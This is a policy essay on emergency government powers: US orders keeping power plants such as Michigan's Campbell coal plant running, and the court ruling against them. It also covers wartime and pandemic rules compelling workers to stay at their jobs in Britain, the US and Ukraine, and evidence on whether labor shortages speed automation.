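Workers who take a risk for everyone else deserve extra pay, but a bonus paid only once they reach 250 mSv gives them a reason to stay when they should leave. Workers' ages also matter. In 2011 a retired Japanese engineer, Yasuteru Yamada, gathered a group of older people who offered to replace younger workers at Fukushima. They reasoned that many of them would die of something else before a radiation-induced cancer could appear.

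Japan's present rules require consent in advance: only people who have been trained and have agreed in writing may work under the 250 mSv limit. An employee may still sign because he fears for his career, but he at least has time to think about it. A higher limit can also make consent easier to respect, because each worker can do more before reaching it. A plant might then need 40 people instead of 100, and could find enough volunteers without ordering anyone in.

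## Emergency orders that keep power plants running past environmental limits

When a government lets a power plant emit more than its permit allows, nobody asks for the consent of people living downwind, whereas Japan's nuclear workers must consent to an emergency radiation dose. In the United States, the main law for quickly authorizing such emissions is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. Since May 2025, the Energy Department has also used it to stop old plants from closing.

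### Who can order a plant to run

The energy secretary has the authority to issue these orders. The statute still gives it to "the Commission", but a later law transferred it to the secretary, as the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026) notes. The secretary can act during any war in which the United States is engaged. Otherwise he must determine that an emergency exists because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, power plants, transmission lines, fuel or water, or "other causes". He can then order plants to generate electricity and grid companies to deliver it, without a request or a prior hearing. Plant owners can recover their costs from electricity customers.

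The section originally did not address what would happen if the ordered plant broke an environmental limit. This gap mattered in August 2005, when Mirant shut down its Potomac River plant, a 482-megawatt coal plant in Alexandria, Virginia. The company's own modeling had shown that the plant could push nearby pollution above federal air quality standards. The shutdown left central Washington dependent on two transmission lines, and if both failed, much of the capital would lose power. The city's utility regulator asked the Energy Department to step in.

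In December 2005 the department ordered Mirant to generate whatever the area needed, up to the plant's full capacity, whenever either line was out of service, even if this breached air standards. When both lines were working, Mirant had to keep units running or ready to start, but only as far as it could without contributing significantly to a breach. The department kept these arrangements in place until new lines into the city were ready in mid-2007.

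### The 2015 amendment

Mirant and other owners complained that they could obey a federal order and still face penalties or lawsuits over the pollution. Congress responded in a December 2015 highway bill. Breaking an environmental rule no longer counts as a violation if a plant had to do so to comply with an order. The protection covers federal, state and local rules. It also blocks citizen suits, which an agency cannot do by choosing not to enforce a rule. Like the immunity in the Defense Production Act, it still applies if a court later strikes down the order. But it covers only environmental law, so a plant under an order must still meet its safety and labor rules.

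In return, Congress limited any order that might conflict with an environmental rule. The order must require generation only during the hours needed to meet the emergency, follow environmental rules as far as practicable and minimize environmental harm. It expires after at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Before each renewal, the secretary must consult the federal agency responsible for the environmental rule, usually the Environmental Protection Agency, and either adopt its conditions or explain publicly why they would hinder the emergency response.

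This procedure best fits emergencies like the Texas freeze of February 2021. On February 14 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, asked for permission to run certain plants above their limits, and the department agreed the same day. Until February 19, those plants could exceed their limits for sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, mercury, carbon monoxide and wastewater, but only while ERCOT was in the second or third of its three emergency levels. The order capped how long the extra pollution could last but not its tonnage, and ERCOT had to report the hours and breaches afterward. Millions of Texans still lost power. Frozen equipment and a shortage of gas, which the order could not fix, caused most of the plant failures.

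At least one earlier order lasted longer. In 2017 the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic region asked the department to keep two coal units at Yorktown, Virginia, available when they would otherwise have closed because of a federal limit on mercury. The department renewed the order every 90 days until a new transmission line was finished in early 2019. As at Potomac River, a body responsible for the power supply had requested the order, and it ended when a specific transmission line was ready.

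### The orders since May 2025

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in West Olive, Michigan, can produce 1,420 megawatts, according to the Department of Energy. In 2021 its owner, Consumers Energy, announced that it would close the plant 15 years before the end of its design life. Michigan's utility regulator and MISO, which runs the grid across 15 states, approved the plan, and the company bought a 1,200-megawatt gas plant as part of the replacement. Campbell was due to close on May 31, 2025.

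On May 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the grid operator MISO and Consumers Energy to "take all measures necessary" to keep the company's J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan available, according to Earthjustice's *Request for Rehearing of Order No. 202-25-3* (2025). Neither had asked for the order. Ari Peskoe, an electricity law scholar, told Utility Dive that until that month the Energy Department's practice had been "not to actively search for emergencies" but to wait for requests. Consumers Energy paused decommissioning and complied.

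Wright has since renewed the order six times. Within the same 18 months, he issued similar orders for other plants. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists Centralia in Washington state, Culley and Schahfer in Indiana, and Craig in Colorado. The department also kept open an oil and gas plant at Eddystone, Pennsylvania, and a coal plant in Florida. Including the plant in the original order, the total is seven plants in six states.

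Costs at Campbell had passed $248 million by June 2026, or about $642,000 a day, according to Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026), which cites the company's financial filings. By November the company put its spending at more than $300 million, according to Walton's *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group that is suing over the orders, estimates that all of them together have cost customers more than $600 million.

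Consumers Energy has little reason to resist the orders as long as others pay for them. Federal regulators let it spread the Campbell plant's costs over customers in 11 states and a Canadian province, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel to Challenge 6th Unlawful DOE Order* (2026). The company did join the court case, but to protect its right to recover those costs. Michigan argues that if the orders are unlawful, charging customers for them is too.

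### Delaying a retirement and overriding a limit

Campbell's owner planned to close the plant because it judged that other sources would be cheaper and cleaner, and the state had agreed. No emission limit was forcing the closure, unlike at Yorktown, where the mercury rule was. The Campbell orders are therefore not well described as permission to pollute, as critics often call them, or as the rescue from environmental rules that defenders describe.

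The orders also leave most environmental duties in place. The sixth order, issued in August 2026, requires the plant to meet environmental rules "to the maximum extent feasible" and to keep paying fees and buying emission allowances. But a plant that complies with its permit can still emit much more than a closed one. Campbell generated 1.43 million megawatt-hours from January to May 2026. Coal plants emit roughly a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so it released about 1.4 million tons, possibly without breaking any limit. The net increase in emissions was smaller because some of the plants that would have replaced Campbell also burn fuel.

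The Energy Department tells MISO to use *economic dispatch*, running Campbell whenever its power is cheaper than the alternatives. This lowers customers' bills, since an idle plant earns nothing. But it also means burning coal when nobody fears a blackout, and under the 2015 amendment, an order that may conflict with environmental rules can require generation only during the hours the emergency makes necessary. The *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay*, filed by environmental groups as the Public Interest Organizations, argues separately that there is no emergency and that the orders lack the required environmental conditions. A court could accept either argument and reject the other. When the department consulted the Environmental Protection Agency on the sixth order, the agency proposed no conditions.

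Delaying a plant's retirement can also conflict with environmental rules later. Federal wastewater rules are less strict for coal plants that commit to stop burning coal by the end of 2028. Consumers Energy's *2025 SEEG JHC NOPP Annual Progress Report* (2025) shows that the date for a final shutdown step at Campbell was pushed back several times and then left open. A delay into 2027 would not necessarily break such a commitment, but if the emergency orders are renewed past 2028, the plant could keep polluting under terms meant for plants about to close.

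### Whether there was an emergency

The department bases its case mainly on forecasts. In May 2025 the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid rated MISO's region at elevated risk of running short of reserves when demand was high or output low. Michigan had closed about 2,700 megawatts of coal plants since 2020. Demand is also growing quickly, partly because of data centers for AI, and new plants take years to build. In January 2026 the same body rated the region at high risk of shortfalls over the following five years.

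The department can also point to Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, when MISO declared the second of its three energy emergency levels for its northern and central regions. Campbell ran at more than 650 megawatts every day of the storm, according to T&D World's *U.S. Secretary of Energy Renews Emergency Order*. Wright argues in the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) that keeping such plants available "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives".

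Opponents reply that the region never needed Campbell to avoid an outage. The plant's output during the storm does not settle whether it was needed, because under economic dispatch it would have run whenever it was competitive. Settling that would require calculating whether other plants could have supplied the 650 megawatts, about 0.6 percent of the region's winter peak. The sixth order reports MISO's alerts and Campbell's output but does not include that calculation. It also cites the plant's steady generation as proof of its importance, although Campbell used only about 28 percent of its capacity in the first five months of 2026. The order itself reports that the standards body had rated the region's risk as normal for that winter.

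The better argument for the orders is that closing a plant is hard to undo. Workers find other jobs, contracts and permits lapse, and crews start dismantling the equipment. If Campbell closes and the forecasts of a shortage prove right in 2028, nobody will be able to switch it back on, so an official who waits until the shortage is obvious may act too late.

But this argument supports keeping almost any power plant open, since forecasters can nearly always find some risk within five years. It also leaves out what the owner and the state had already done about the risk. Two economists who study electricity markets, Joskow and Schmalensee (2025), supported the challengers in court in *Brief of the Niskanen Center*.

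### The ruling of September 2026

The government told the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that only the government could decide whether an energy emergency existed, according to Inside Climate News. At the May 2026 hearing, the three judges pressed both sides on timing. One question was about a serious shortage that was still some way off but might be preventable only by acting immediately, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Debate Energy Emergency Keeping Coal Plants Open* (2026).

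On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled unanimously against the department in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the department can use section 202(c) only when there is a risk that too little electricity will cause "substantial harm", and only if the department itself, not the states, needs to act at once. The secretary can therefore act before a blackout, but he has to show that immediate action is needed and that the states, utilities and grid operators cannot or will not take it.

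Pillard based the second requirement on the structure of the Act. Section 202(a) helps utilities plan supplies together voluntarily. Section 202(b) lets the federal government compel a connection or a sale of power, but only if a state or utility asks. Section 202(c) comes last and needs no request, so she read it as a last resort. States have also decided which plants to build and close for almost a century, and the department's reading would have let it choose any state's power sources without going through the state's planning process. Campbell was a poor case for a last resort because the state and MISO had reviewed its closure and found that the replacements more than made up for the lost plant.

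Pillard also wrote that the government had previously used the power for short-term crises, such as blackouts caused by war or extreme weather. That slightly oversimplifies the history, given how long the Potomac River and Yorktown orders lasted. But those orders addressed a specific gap in the grid that local officials or the grid operator had identified, so they would probably have a better chance of passing her test than the Campbell order did.

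The ruling narrows the meaning of "emergency" but not the statute's other ground, war. During a war, the secretary would not need to find a shortage before issuing an order, though a court could still ask whether the order served the purpose.

### Sixteen months under orders before a ruling

The challengers moved quickly, but each order expired long before the court could judge it:

| Campbell order | Issued | Expiry | The legal challenge meanwhile |
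|---|---|---|---|
| First | May 23, 2025 | August 21, 2025 | Opponents ask the department to reconsider in June; Michigan goes to court on July 24 |
| Second | August 20, 2025 | November 19, 2025 | The department answers the June requests on September 8 |
| Third | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | Michigan asks for an immediate halt |
| Fourth | February 17, 2026 | May 18, 2026 | The judges hear the case on May 15 |
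| Fifth | May 2026 | August 16, 2026 | The parties wait for a decision |
| Sixth | August 14, 2026 | November 14, 2026 | The court rules on September 11 |
| Seventh | November 13, 2026 | February 12, 2027 | The court refuses to reconsider |

By the day of the ruling, Campbell had stayed open 468 days past its planned retirement. The first order, the only one the court was reviewing, had expired more than a year earlier. The Act causes part of the delay by requiring opponents to ask the department to reconsider before they can sue. The department formally answered the requests on the first two orders after those orders had expired, the second in the Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026). Michigan did not have to wait for the first answer before suing, but the court then took almost 14 months to decide.

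A court can suspend an order while it considers the case, and doing so would have made the review much more useful. Judges are wary of this when the government warns of blackouts. If they wrongly let a plant close, people could lose heat in a storm, which is worse than the added expense and pollution of wrongly keeping it open for a year. Their caution is reasonable in any one case, but it means that a secretary who predicts a disaster can usually expect to keep a plant open for a year or more.

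The plant stayed open even after the challengers won in court. The department asked the full court to rehear the case, and a group of states led by West Virginia supported it, arguing that the ruling had weakened the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). Before the court answered, Wright issued the seventh order. The Associated Press described this as defying the court (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*). Strictly, it did not, because the judges had set aside only the first order, and nothing in that order was left to obey. But the department justified the seventh order by saying that the conditions behind the first persisted, and the court had already found those conditions inadequate.

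The D.C. Circuit then rejected the department's bid to overturn the decision (Howland, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*, December 8, 2026). The department can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Opponents of the later Campbell orders and of the orders for other plants now have a strong precedent. But each plant has its own closure plan and grid, so the department could try to show that one of them meets the new test.

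The ruling may do more to deter future orders than it did to stop this one. A utility that receives an order will be less confident of recovering its costs, and a secretary who issues one has to explain why the state cannot handle the problem. Neither change would have mattered much in Texas in 2021, when the emergency order lasted five days.

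## Orders that keep people at work

The orders that kept Michigan's Campbell coal plant open bound its owner and the grid operator, but the plant's workers could still resign. In larger emergencies, governments have also limited workers' freedom to quit, turn down a job or strike. They have mostly used four tools, which differ in what happens to someone who refuses:

| Tool | Example | What a worker risks by refusing |
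|---|---|---|
| Barring people from quitting | British munitions works, 1915 to 1917 | Weeks without work, because nobody else may hire him |
| Conscripting people into jobs | British coal mines, 1943 to 1945 | Prosecution and possibly prison |
| Exempting people from the draft while they stay in a job | Ukraine since 2022 | Being called up |
| Naming people essential, so that they may go to work | United States, 2020 | No penalty from the state, though the employer may fire him |

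### Leaving certificates

Under the Munitions of War Act of 1915, munitions workers could resign, but other employers could not hire them for six weeks unless they had a *leaving certificate*, which showed that the old employer had agreed to let them go. A worker whose employer refused could ask a munitions tribunal for a certificate.

Suppose a man earning 40 shillings a week could get 45 elsewhere. Six weeks without pay would cost him 240 shillings, so he would need 48 weeks at the higher wage to make up the loss. He also could not credibly threaten to leave if his employer refused him a raise.

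Employers had no matching duty to keep their workers, as an MP complained in March 1917 (Hansard 1917). Lloyd George had said in 1915 that an employer could rarely justify refusing a certificate unless he was prepared to go on employing the man, but he left each case to the tribunals (Hansard 1915). Rubin describes a Bradford laborer who left a railway for a dye works that paid 5 shillings a week more. The railway made the dye works discharge him but did not take him back, and he was still out of work three weeks later. David Kirkwood, a Clydeside shop steward, told Lloyd George that he was as much a slave to his employer as if the employer's initial were branded on his forehead.

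In March 1917 the government refused to shorten the six weeks. Workers went on strike in May, and official commissions on industrial unrest listed the loss of personal freedom among its causes. The government abolished the certificates that October. Parker (1957), in *Manpower*, the official history of Britain's labor policy in the Second World War, calls the certificates a perpetual grievance.

Ministers worried that skilled men would now leave for better-paid but less important work. Many earned a fixed time wage, and semi-skilled workers on piece rates sometimes earned more. The government therefore gave skilled time workers in engineering and foundries a bonus of 12½ percent. Other workers demanded the same, and by the summer of 1918 all men on munitions work were getting it.

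Six weeks after the change, a junior minister told the Commons that there had been no general dislocation (Hansard, 1917). Toolroom workers, who made the tools and gauges that less skilled workers relied on, had moved in considerable numbers, and some men were using their freedom to push for higher wages. He credited the bonus with reducing movement. It was too early to judge the effect on output, as he partly acknowledged, and munitions work also gave many men another reason to stay, some protection from conscription. Still, the government had found that it could keep most of its workers by paying them more.

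### The Essential Work Order

Ernest Bevin, who had led the dockers' union before the Second World War, was reluctant as wartime minister of labour to force people to work for private employers. To address this concern, his officials proposed in the winter of 1940 to 1941 that the state require workers to stay at a private firm only if it also controlled how the firm treated them.

The Essential Work Order of March 1941 let the minister list a firm as essential once he was satisfied with its pay, conditions and welfare arrangements. He could list it provisionally while officials checked. A worker could leave a listed firm only with permission from the National Service officer, a ministry official. The employer needed permission to dismiss anyone except for serious misconduct. Either side could appeal to a local board with one member from the employers, one from the workers and an independent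 chairman.

In return, workers got a guaranteed wage even when the firm had nothing for them to do, as long as they were available and willing to do other reasonable work. If bombs destroyed a factory, its owner normally had to keep paying the workers for at least a week. By December 1941 the order and its versions for particular industries covered about 30,000 firms and building sites and more than 5 million workers.

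The bargain changed most at the docks. Before the war, employers hired dockers by the half day, and men who weren't picked went unpaid. Under the new scheme, dockers had to attend eleven hiring calls a week and move to another port if told to. Those left without work received attendance money from an employer-financed fund. Bevin had campaigned for steadier dock work for years, and the war gave him the power to impose it. Merchant seamen also began to receive pay between voyages.

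Later changes reduced some of the workers' gains. At first an employer had to keep paying a man suspended for misconduct, but from July 1941 he could suspend him for three days without pay. A revised order in March 1942 let employers stop a worker's guaranteed wage if an illegal strike by others at the firm left him with nothing to do, according to the Ministry of Labour Gazette's *Employment, Wages, Cost of Living, and Trade Disputes in February* (1942). A worker who lost his wage this way was free to leave the job.

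Parker thinks the order was perhaps the most effective and least resented form of civilian compulsion in wartime Britain, because it bound both employers and workers. He wrote with help from the ministry's officials, so his praise needs some caution. In September 1942 an MP blamed a number of disputes on employers who could dismiss workers freely while workers could not leave, and Bevin had to explain that listed firms did not have this freedom (Hansard, 1942). But another MP, before raising complaints about the orders, accepted that they had brought workers "substantial benefit" (Hansard, 1942).

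Bevin could also direct people into particular jobs. His ministry issued about 1.09 million of these directions between 1940 and 1945, but about 762,000 of them moved men between building sites, and one builder could receive several. Most other people took the job the labor exchange offered, often because they knew it could compel them.

By March 1949 only the appeal boards survived from the general Essential Work Orders, but the government kept some control of the labor market through a separate 1947 order on hiring, which was still fully in force (Hansard).

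### The coal ballot

The Essential Work Order reached coal mining too late, in May 1941. Britain had lost its coal exports to France and Italy in mid-1940, and many younger miners had left for the army or factories. By the spring of 1941, more than 70,000 miners were in the forces or in industries that the order now stopped them from leaving. In June the government asked 50,000 former miners to return voluntarily, but very few did, so in July it required everyone who had left the industry since 1935 to register. By late December the workforce had grown by about 17,000, according to the Ministry of Labour Gazette.

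Miners then began leaving faster than new ones joined. In July 1943 Bevin told Parliament that the mines employed about 700,000 people and needed 20,000 more. A publicity campaign attracted too few volunteers, and in December he began sending some young men due for military service to the mines instead.

Ernest Bevin chose the conscripts by lottery. Every man had a national service registration number, and at each draw officials picked a digit from 0 to 9. If they drew a 6, men whose numbers ended in 6, about one in ten, went to the mines. Officials drew two digits when the mines needed more recruits, and matched the last two figures of the number when they needed fewer. They exempted only aircrew, submarine technicians and men in a few highly skilled trades. Cadet corps members were not exempt, because nearly every boy at the expensive private schools would then have avoided the mines. The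 War Cabinet believed that the public would accept the scheme only if people trusted the draw to be impartial, according to The National Archives.

The men disliked it, and about 40 percent appealed, many because they would rather have fought. By May 1945 the appeal boards had rejected 8,153 of the 8,619 appeals they had heard. Of the first 16,000 men chosen, the authorities prosecuted about 500 for refusing to go or for leaving, and courts jailed 143. Bevin eventually decided that a man who still refused after two prison terms, or one three-month term, should go into the army if he was fit.

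The government hoped for 50,000 conscripts in 1944 but got 15,000, mainly because it could not train them fast enough. The scheme supplied 21,800 men before it ended with the war in Europe. Only 6,000 to 7,000 of them cut coal. Most of the others helped indirectly, by doing simpler underground jobs that freed about 11,000 experienced men to move to the coal face.

The conscripts were also unwilling workers. In a sample from March 1946, conscripts and men who had chosen the mines over the forces missed about twice as many shifts as regular miners. Sickness and accidents explain much of this, since the newcomers were not used to heavy work. Absence also rose among miners as a whole, from 6.4 percent of shifts in 1938 to 16.3 percent in 1945. The ballot helped keep up the number of miners but did little to make anyone want to work in the mines, and few conscripts considered staying.

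### American job controls

The United States never passed a general law to stop people from quitting. From August 1942, employers in one war center after another agreed not to hire anyone from an essential firm without a *certificate of availability* from that firm or the public employment service. This resembled the British leaving certificate but was much weaker, because employers complied voluntarily and a worker could get around the rule by getting himself fired. In November 1943 officials refused 2.3 percent of requests for certificates in the San Francisco area and 8.3 percent in Los Angeles, according to *Allocating Labor Supply*, a chapter of an official history.

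Workers kept leaving their jobs, and about 6 percent of factory workers quit in September 1943 alone. Boeing's Seattle plant had hired 250,000 people in three years but had a workforce of only 39,000. New controls on the West Coast that autumn steered job seekers to the most urgent plants but did not reduce turnover. Time noted that the head of the War Manpower Commission, which ran the controls, could order an employer to give up a worker but could not force the worker to move.

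The draft gave the government more leverage, because a man with a deferment for essential work had a strong reason to keep his job. Farmers benefited most. Congress told draft boards in November 1942 to defer essential farm workers, and by September 1943 farm deferments amounted to 47 percent of the men aged 18 to 44 who had worked in agriculture in 1940, compared with 7 percent for all other industries. Aircraft and ships mattered to the war too, and the gap owed a good deal to farmers' influence in Congress.

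In December 1944 the draft system threatened to reclassify deferred men who left their jobs without permission. By June 1945 it had inducted about 45,000 of them, including some who would normally have failed the army's physical standards. The army usually put them in a camp briefly and then offered to let them return to their old jobs as reservists, and few declined.

Bills for a general labor draft failed repeatedly. One, introduced in February 1943 and revised in January 1944, would have made men aged 18 to 65 and women aged 18 to 50 liable for war work. President Roosevelt and the armed services wanted a national service law, but unions, employers and farm groups opposed the bill, and it never left committee. In early 1945 the House passed a bill that would have held draft-registered men in essential jobs. The Senate preferred to penalize employers, and the two chambers had not agreed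 when Germany surrendered.

The official history argues that labor shortages never held back American production enough to force Congress to act. About 9 million Americans were unemployed in mid-1940, and the labor force had about 5 million more women by mid-1943. *Mobilizing Labor*, an earlier chapter of the same history, reports that shortages of materials and machine tools were always worse. Britain was using nearly everyone available by 1943. The comparison suggests that a democracy will conscript labor when it runs out of people to hire, though it cannot show how much Americans' stronger distrust of compulsion also mattered.

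### The essential-worker list of 2020

In March 2020 American states began ordering people to stay at home. Without exemptions, these orders would have stopped power plant operators, truckers and grocery workers from going to work. On March 19 the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a list of essential infrastructure workers to help states decide whom to exempt. The list had legal force only where a state or city adopted it, and states differed over which businesses to include.

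Being on the list allowed people to go to work but did not require them to. Many still had little choice, because someone who quit out of a general fear of infection usually could not collect unemployment benefits. A worker whose employer had closed could collect them, plus a federal supplement of $600 a week until late July, so a cashier who stayed at work might earn less than a laid-off colleague. Some employers paid temporary bonuses, but the designation brought no extra pay, guaranteed wage or right to protective equipment.

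In April federal health officials also advised that essential workers exposed to the virus could keep working if they had no symptoms and took precautions. The advice made sense for a control room with few qualified operators, but it was harder to justify in a crowded workplace whose staff were easier to replace.

### The meatpacking order

Meatpacking plants were among the most crowded workplaces, with workers standing shoulder to shoulder along fast-moving lines. By late April 2020, outbreaks had closed about 20 American plants, and pork production had fallen sharply. On April 28, President Trump issued an executive order under the Defense Production Act that newspapers widely described as ordering the plants to stay open.

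The order's legal effect was more limited. It declared meat and poultry critical materials, delegated the president's powers over priorities and allocation to the agriculture secretary, Sonny Perdue, and directed him to take appropriate action to keep processors operating in line with federal health guidance. It did not itself require any plant to open, and under the Act it could not require anyone to work. Perdue wrote to companies and governors urging them to reopen plants, but his department is not known to have issued a binding order.

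The order still gave companies a strong argument against local health officials who wanted to close a plant. On the same day, the Labor Department said it would consider employers' good-faith efforts when enforcing safety rules and might support employers in court. The health guidance was advisory and qualified many of its recommendations with phrases such as "if feasible".

When the families of workers who had died sued Tyson Foods, the company argued that it had acted under federal direction and that the cases belonged in federal court. Two federal appeals courts rejected this argument in 2021 and 2022. They found that the government had encouraged Tyson to stay open but had not directed its work in the way the law requires for federal jurisdiction. The rulings decided only which court would hear the cases, so they did not settle whether Tyson was liable or how far the Act's immunity clause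 reaches.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted more than 16,000 infections and 86 deaths among meat and poultry workers in 23 states by the end of May 2020. A House subcommittee on the pandemic later obtained figures from five large companies showing at least 59,000 infections and 269 deaths between March 2020 and February 2021. Neither count measures the effect of the order, because many people fell ill before it, some caught the virus outside work, and some plants might have reopened without it.

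The subcommittee's Democratic staff reported in May 2022 that Tyson's lawyers had drafted a proposed executive order, which the industry passed to the Agriculture Department about a week before Trump signed his. The two orders had similar aims and themes. The staff also concluded that companies had exaggerated the risk of a meat shortage, citing large frozen stocks and high pork exports. The North American Meat Institute, the industry's main association, called the report selective and misleading.

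The emails are good evidence that the industry shaped the order. The White House might still have acted without the lobbying, because slaughter had fallen and farmers were killing pigs they could not sell. But a government worried mainly about supply could have required plants to space workers apart and provide sick pay in order to stay open, as Bevin had required decent conditions before listing a firm. Several companies paid bonuses, but some of these went only to people who missed no shifts, which gave the sick a reason to come in.

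### Ukraine's wartime labor law and draft reservations

Ukraine has combined several of these tools since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Martial law bans strikes. A labor law passed that March allowed a working week of up to 60 hours instead of the usual 40 and cut the minimum weekly rest from 42 hours to 24. In July parliament restricted the 60-hour week to workers in critical infrastructure. The March law also let people in combat areas resign at once if their lives were in danger, unless they worked at critical infrastructure sites. Employers at those sites could also refuse them leave.

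Another law, signed in August 2022, allowed firms with up to 250 employees to replace many standard labor protections with individually negotiated contracts for as long as martial law lasted. Supporters said small firms needed flexibility to survive. Unions objected that a worker negotiating alone would have to accept whatever the employer offered. The need for this change is less obvious than the need for longer shifts at a damaged power station.

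The strongest hold on male workers is *reservation*, which keeps them out of the army only as long as they stay in a particular job. Once the government recognizes an employer as critical, the employer can usually reserve up to half of its staff who are liable for service, though arms makers and some others can reserve all of them.

By 2025 officials counted roughly a million or more reserved workers. President Zelensky had put the armed forces at 880,000 that January. Ukraine was badly short of soldiers, yet it was keeping about as many people in critical jobs as it had in uniform, although not all the reserved men would have been fit to fight.

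Reservation gives employers great power over these men, who may put up with a lot to avoid the front. The rules offset this a little by generally requiring that a reserved worker earn at least two and a half times the minimum wage. That threshold was about 21,600 hryvnias a month in 2026, or roughly $500. The pay rule also favors richer firms, which can keep men whom a small food producer may lose.

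### When workers could still bargain

Governments did not always treat workers well, even when they valued their work. Bevin's miners had to buy their own boots, and the meatpackers got advice instead of the enforceable protection they needed. Workers gained most where they could stop production despite the law, or where a minister chose to impose obligations on their employers too.

In 1915, two weeks after the Munitions of War Act banned strikes, 200,000 miners in South Wales walked out. Lloyd George extended the Act to their dispute, but the chairman of the new local tribunal pointed out that mass prosecutions would be futile. The government settled within days by making concessions and prosecuted nobody. Britain banned strikes again in 1940, yet it lost more than 3 million tons of coal to mining disputes in 1944. The bans may still have discouraged smaller strikes. Britain lost 2.45 million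 working days to stoppages in 1916, down from 9.88 million in 1914, but patriotism and compulsory arbitration probably explain part of the fall.

How easily the government could replace a worker mattered too. Training a conscript for simple work in a mine took six weeks, whereas training a reactor operator usually takes more than a year. If the operators at a nuclear plant refused to work, a government could fine or jail them, but it could not quickly replace them.

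## Which crises favor automation and which favor manual control

A *labor-supply shock* is a crisis that takes workers away, such as a pandemic or a draft. A government can respond by ordering people to stay in their jobs or by letting machines take over the work. A *control-system failure* is a crisis in which automated or remote control stops working, or operators can no longer trust it, as can happen after a cyberattack.

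The evidence only partly supports the prediction that sudden labor shortages favor automation and control-system failures favor manual control. The prediction assumes that machines can keep running when workers are sick, and that people can close switches by hand when control screens fail. It falls short mainly because machines take time to buy and install, while some labor shortages last only weeks.

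### Whether COVID-19 sped up automation

In 2020 half the large companies in a World Economic Forum survey said they would speed up the automation of jobs. Actual purchases of industrial robots that year fell in Europe and the Americas, according to Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, the industry's statistical yearbook:

| Robots installed | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
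| Asia and Australia | 284,000 | 255,000 | 274,000 | 385,000 | 404,000 |
| Europe | 76,000 | 74,000 | 66,000 | 82,000 | 85,000 |
| The Americas | 55,000 | 47,000 | 39,000 | 52,000 | 56,000 |

Robot sales recovered strongly in 2021, partly because buyers were catching up. Over 2020 and 2021 combined, Europe installed slightly fewer robots than in the previous two years, and the Americas about a tenth fewer. Asia installed many more, but its purchases had already doubled between 2014 and 2017 without a pandemic. Worldwide installations fell by 2 percent in 2023 and stayed flat in 2024. They rose by 11 percent in 2025, to more than 600,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026).

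*Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis* (Arntz, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) also found a decline, in a survey that asked managers at 3,003 German workplaces about their investments since 2016. It counted only "frontier" technology, meaning equipment that largely controls itself and connects to the firm's central computers. Before the pandemic, about 3 percent of manufacturers a year made their main investment in production equipment of this kind. During the pandemic only 0.5 percent a year did, and almost none gave the pandemic as the reason. The figures imply a smaller fall when lesser investments are included, from roughly 3.3 percent a year to 1.8.

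The German firms did buy tools for remote work, which kept people in their jobs but moved them away from the workplace. A pandemic can therefore empty a site without automating it. The survey could also have missed some purchases that replaced workers, because its definition excludes ordinary industrial robots as an older technology.

The best evidence that a shortage of workers leads to automation comes from China, where travel restrictions kept rural migrants from reaching factories. The share of people working away from their hometowns fell from 26.7 percent in 2018 to 12.2 percent in 2020. Jiang and Li's *COVID-19, Migrants, and Automation in China* compares patent applications in about 2,200 counties between 2015 and 2024. If firms were replacing absent migrants with machines, robot patents should have risen most where migrants had made up more of the population.

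After the pandemic began, a one-standard-deviation higher migrant share in a county was associated with about 4 percent more robot patents, with no change in other patents. The effect appeared only in counties with very low unemployment, presumably because firms elsewhere could hire local people instead. It was small in 2021, grew in 2022, and lasted after the restrictions ended.

Patents record inventions but don't show whether the machines were put to use. The counties with many migrants are also manufacturing centers, where robot makers might have prospered anyway, but this is a less likely explanation because robot patenting followed similar trends in counties with many and few migrants before 2020. Jiang and Li overstate when they say that robot installations stagnated outside China between 2019 and 2022, since Müller's figures show growth of about a sixth in Europe and the Americas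 combined.

Earlier pandemics provide weaker support. Saadi Sedik and Yoo (2021), in *Pandemics and Automation*, studied 18 industries in 40 countries after outbreaks of SARS, H1N1 flu, MERS and Ebola. They estimated that industries installed about 0.35 more robots per 1,000 employees within two years of a pandemic and 0.7 more within four. But H1N1 reached nearly every country in the sample in 2009, leaving almost no unaffected group for comparison. The world was also coming out of a financial crisis then, and robot sales rose quickly afterward. The study controls for world economic growth, but a flu that kept few people from work for long seems unlikely to have caused much of the increase.

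American surveys give different pictures of automation during the pandemic, perhaps because they asked about different things. In a trade survey, Automation World's *Robotics Adoption Survey Finds Ups, Downs, and a Few Surprises*, 75.6 percent of respondents said the pandemic had not led them to buy robots. In late 2021, a third of firms with hiring difficulties told the Federal Reserve that they were introducing or exploring automation, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Rise of the Robots Speeds Up in Pandemic With U.S. Labor Scarce* (2021). Firms that were exploring automation may not have invested in it, but a study of company earnings calls from 2002 to 2024, summarized in ITIF's *Labor Shortages Increase Investment in Automation* (2024), also linked labor shortages to such investment.

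These findings are compatible if the virus itself did little to encourage automation and labor shortages did more. A factory has good reason to buy a robot when it has plenty of orders and cannot find workers, but no reason when its customers have disappeared, even if half its staff are at home. Even with good reason to automate, the shift may not last. *Is the Covid-19 Pandemic Fast-Tracking Automation in Developing Countries?* (2023) found that jobs and vacancies in Colombia fell more in occupations that machines could easily take over, but that the effect did not persist.

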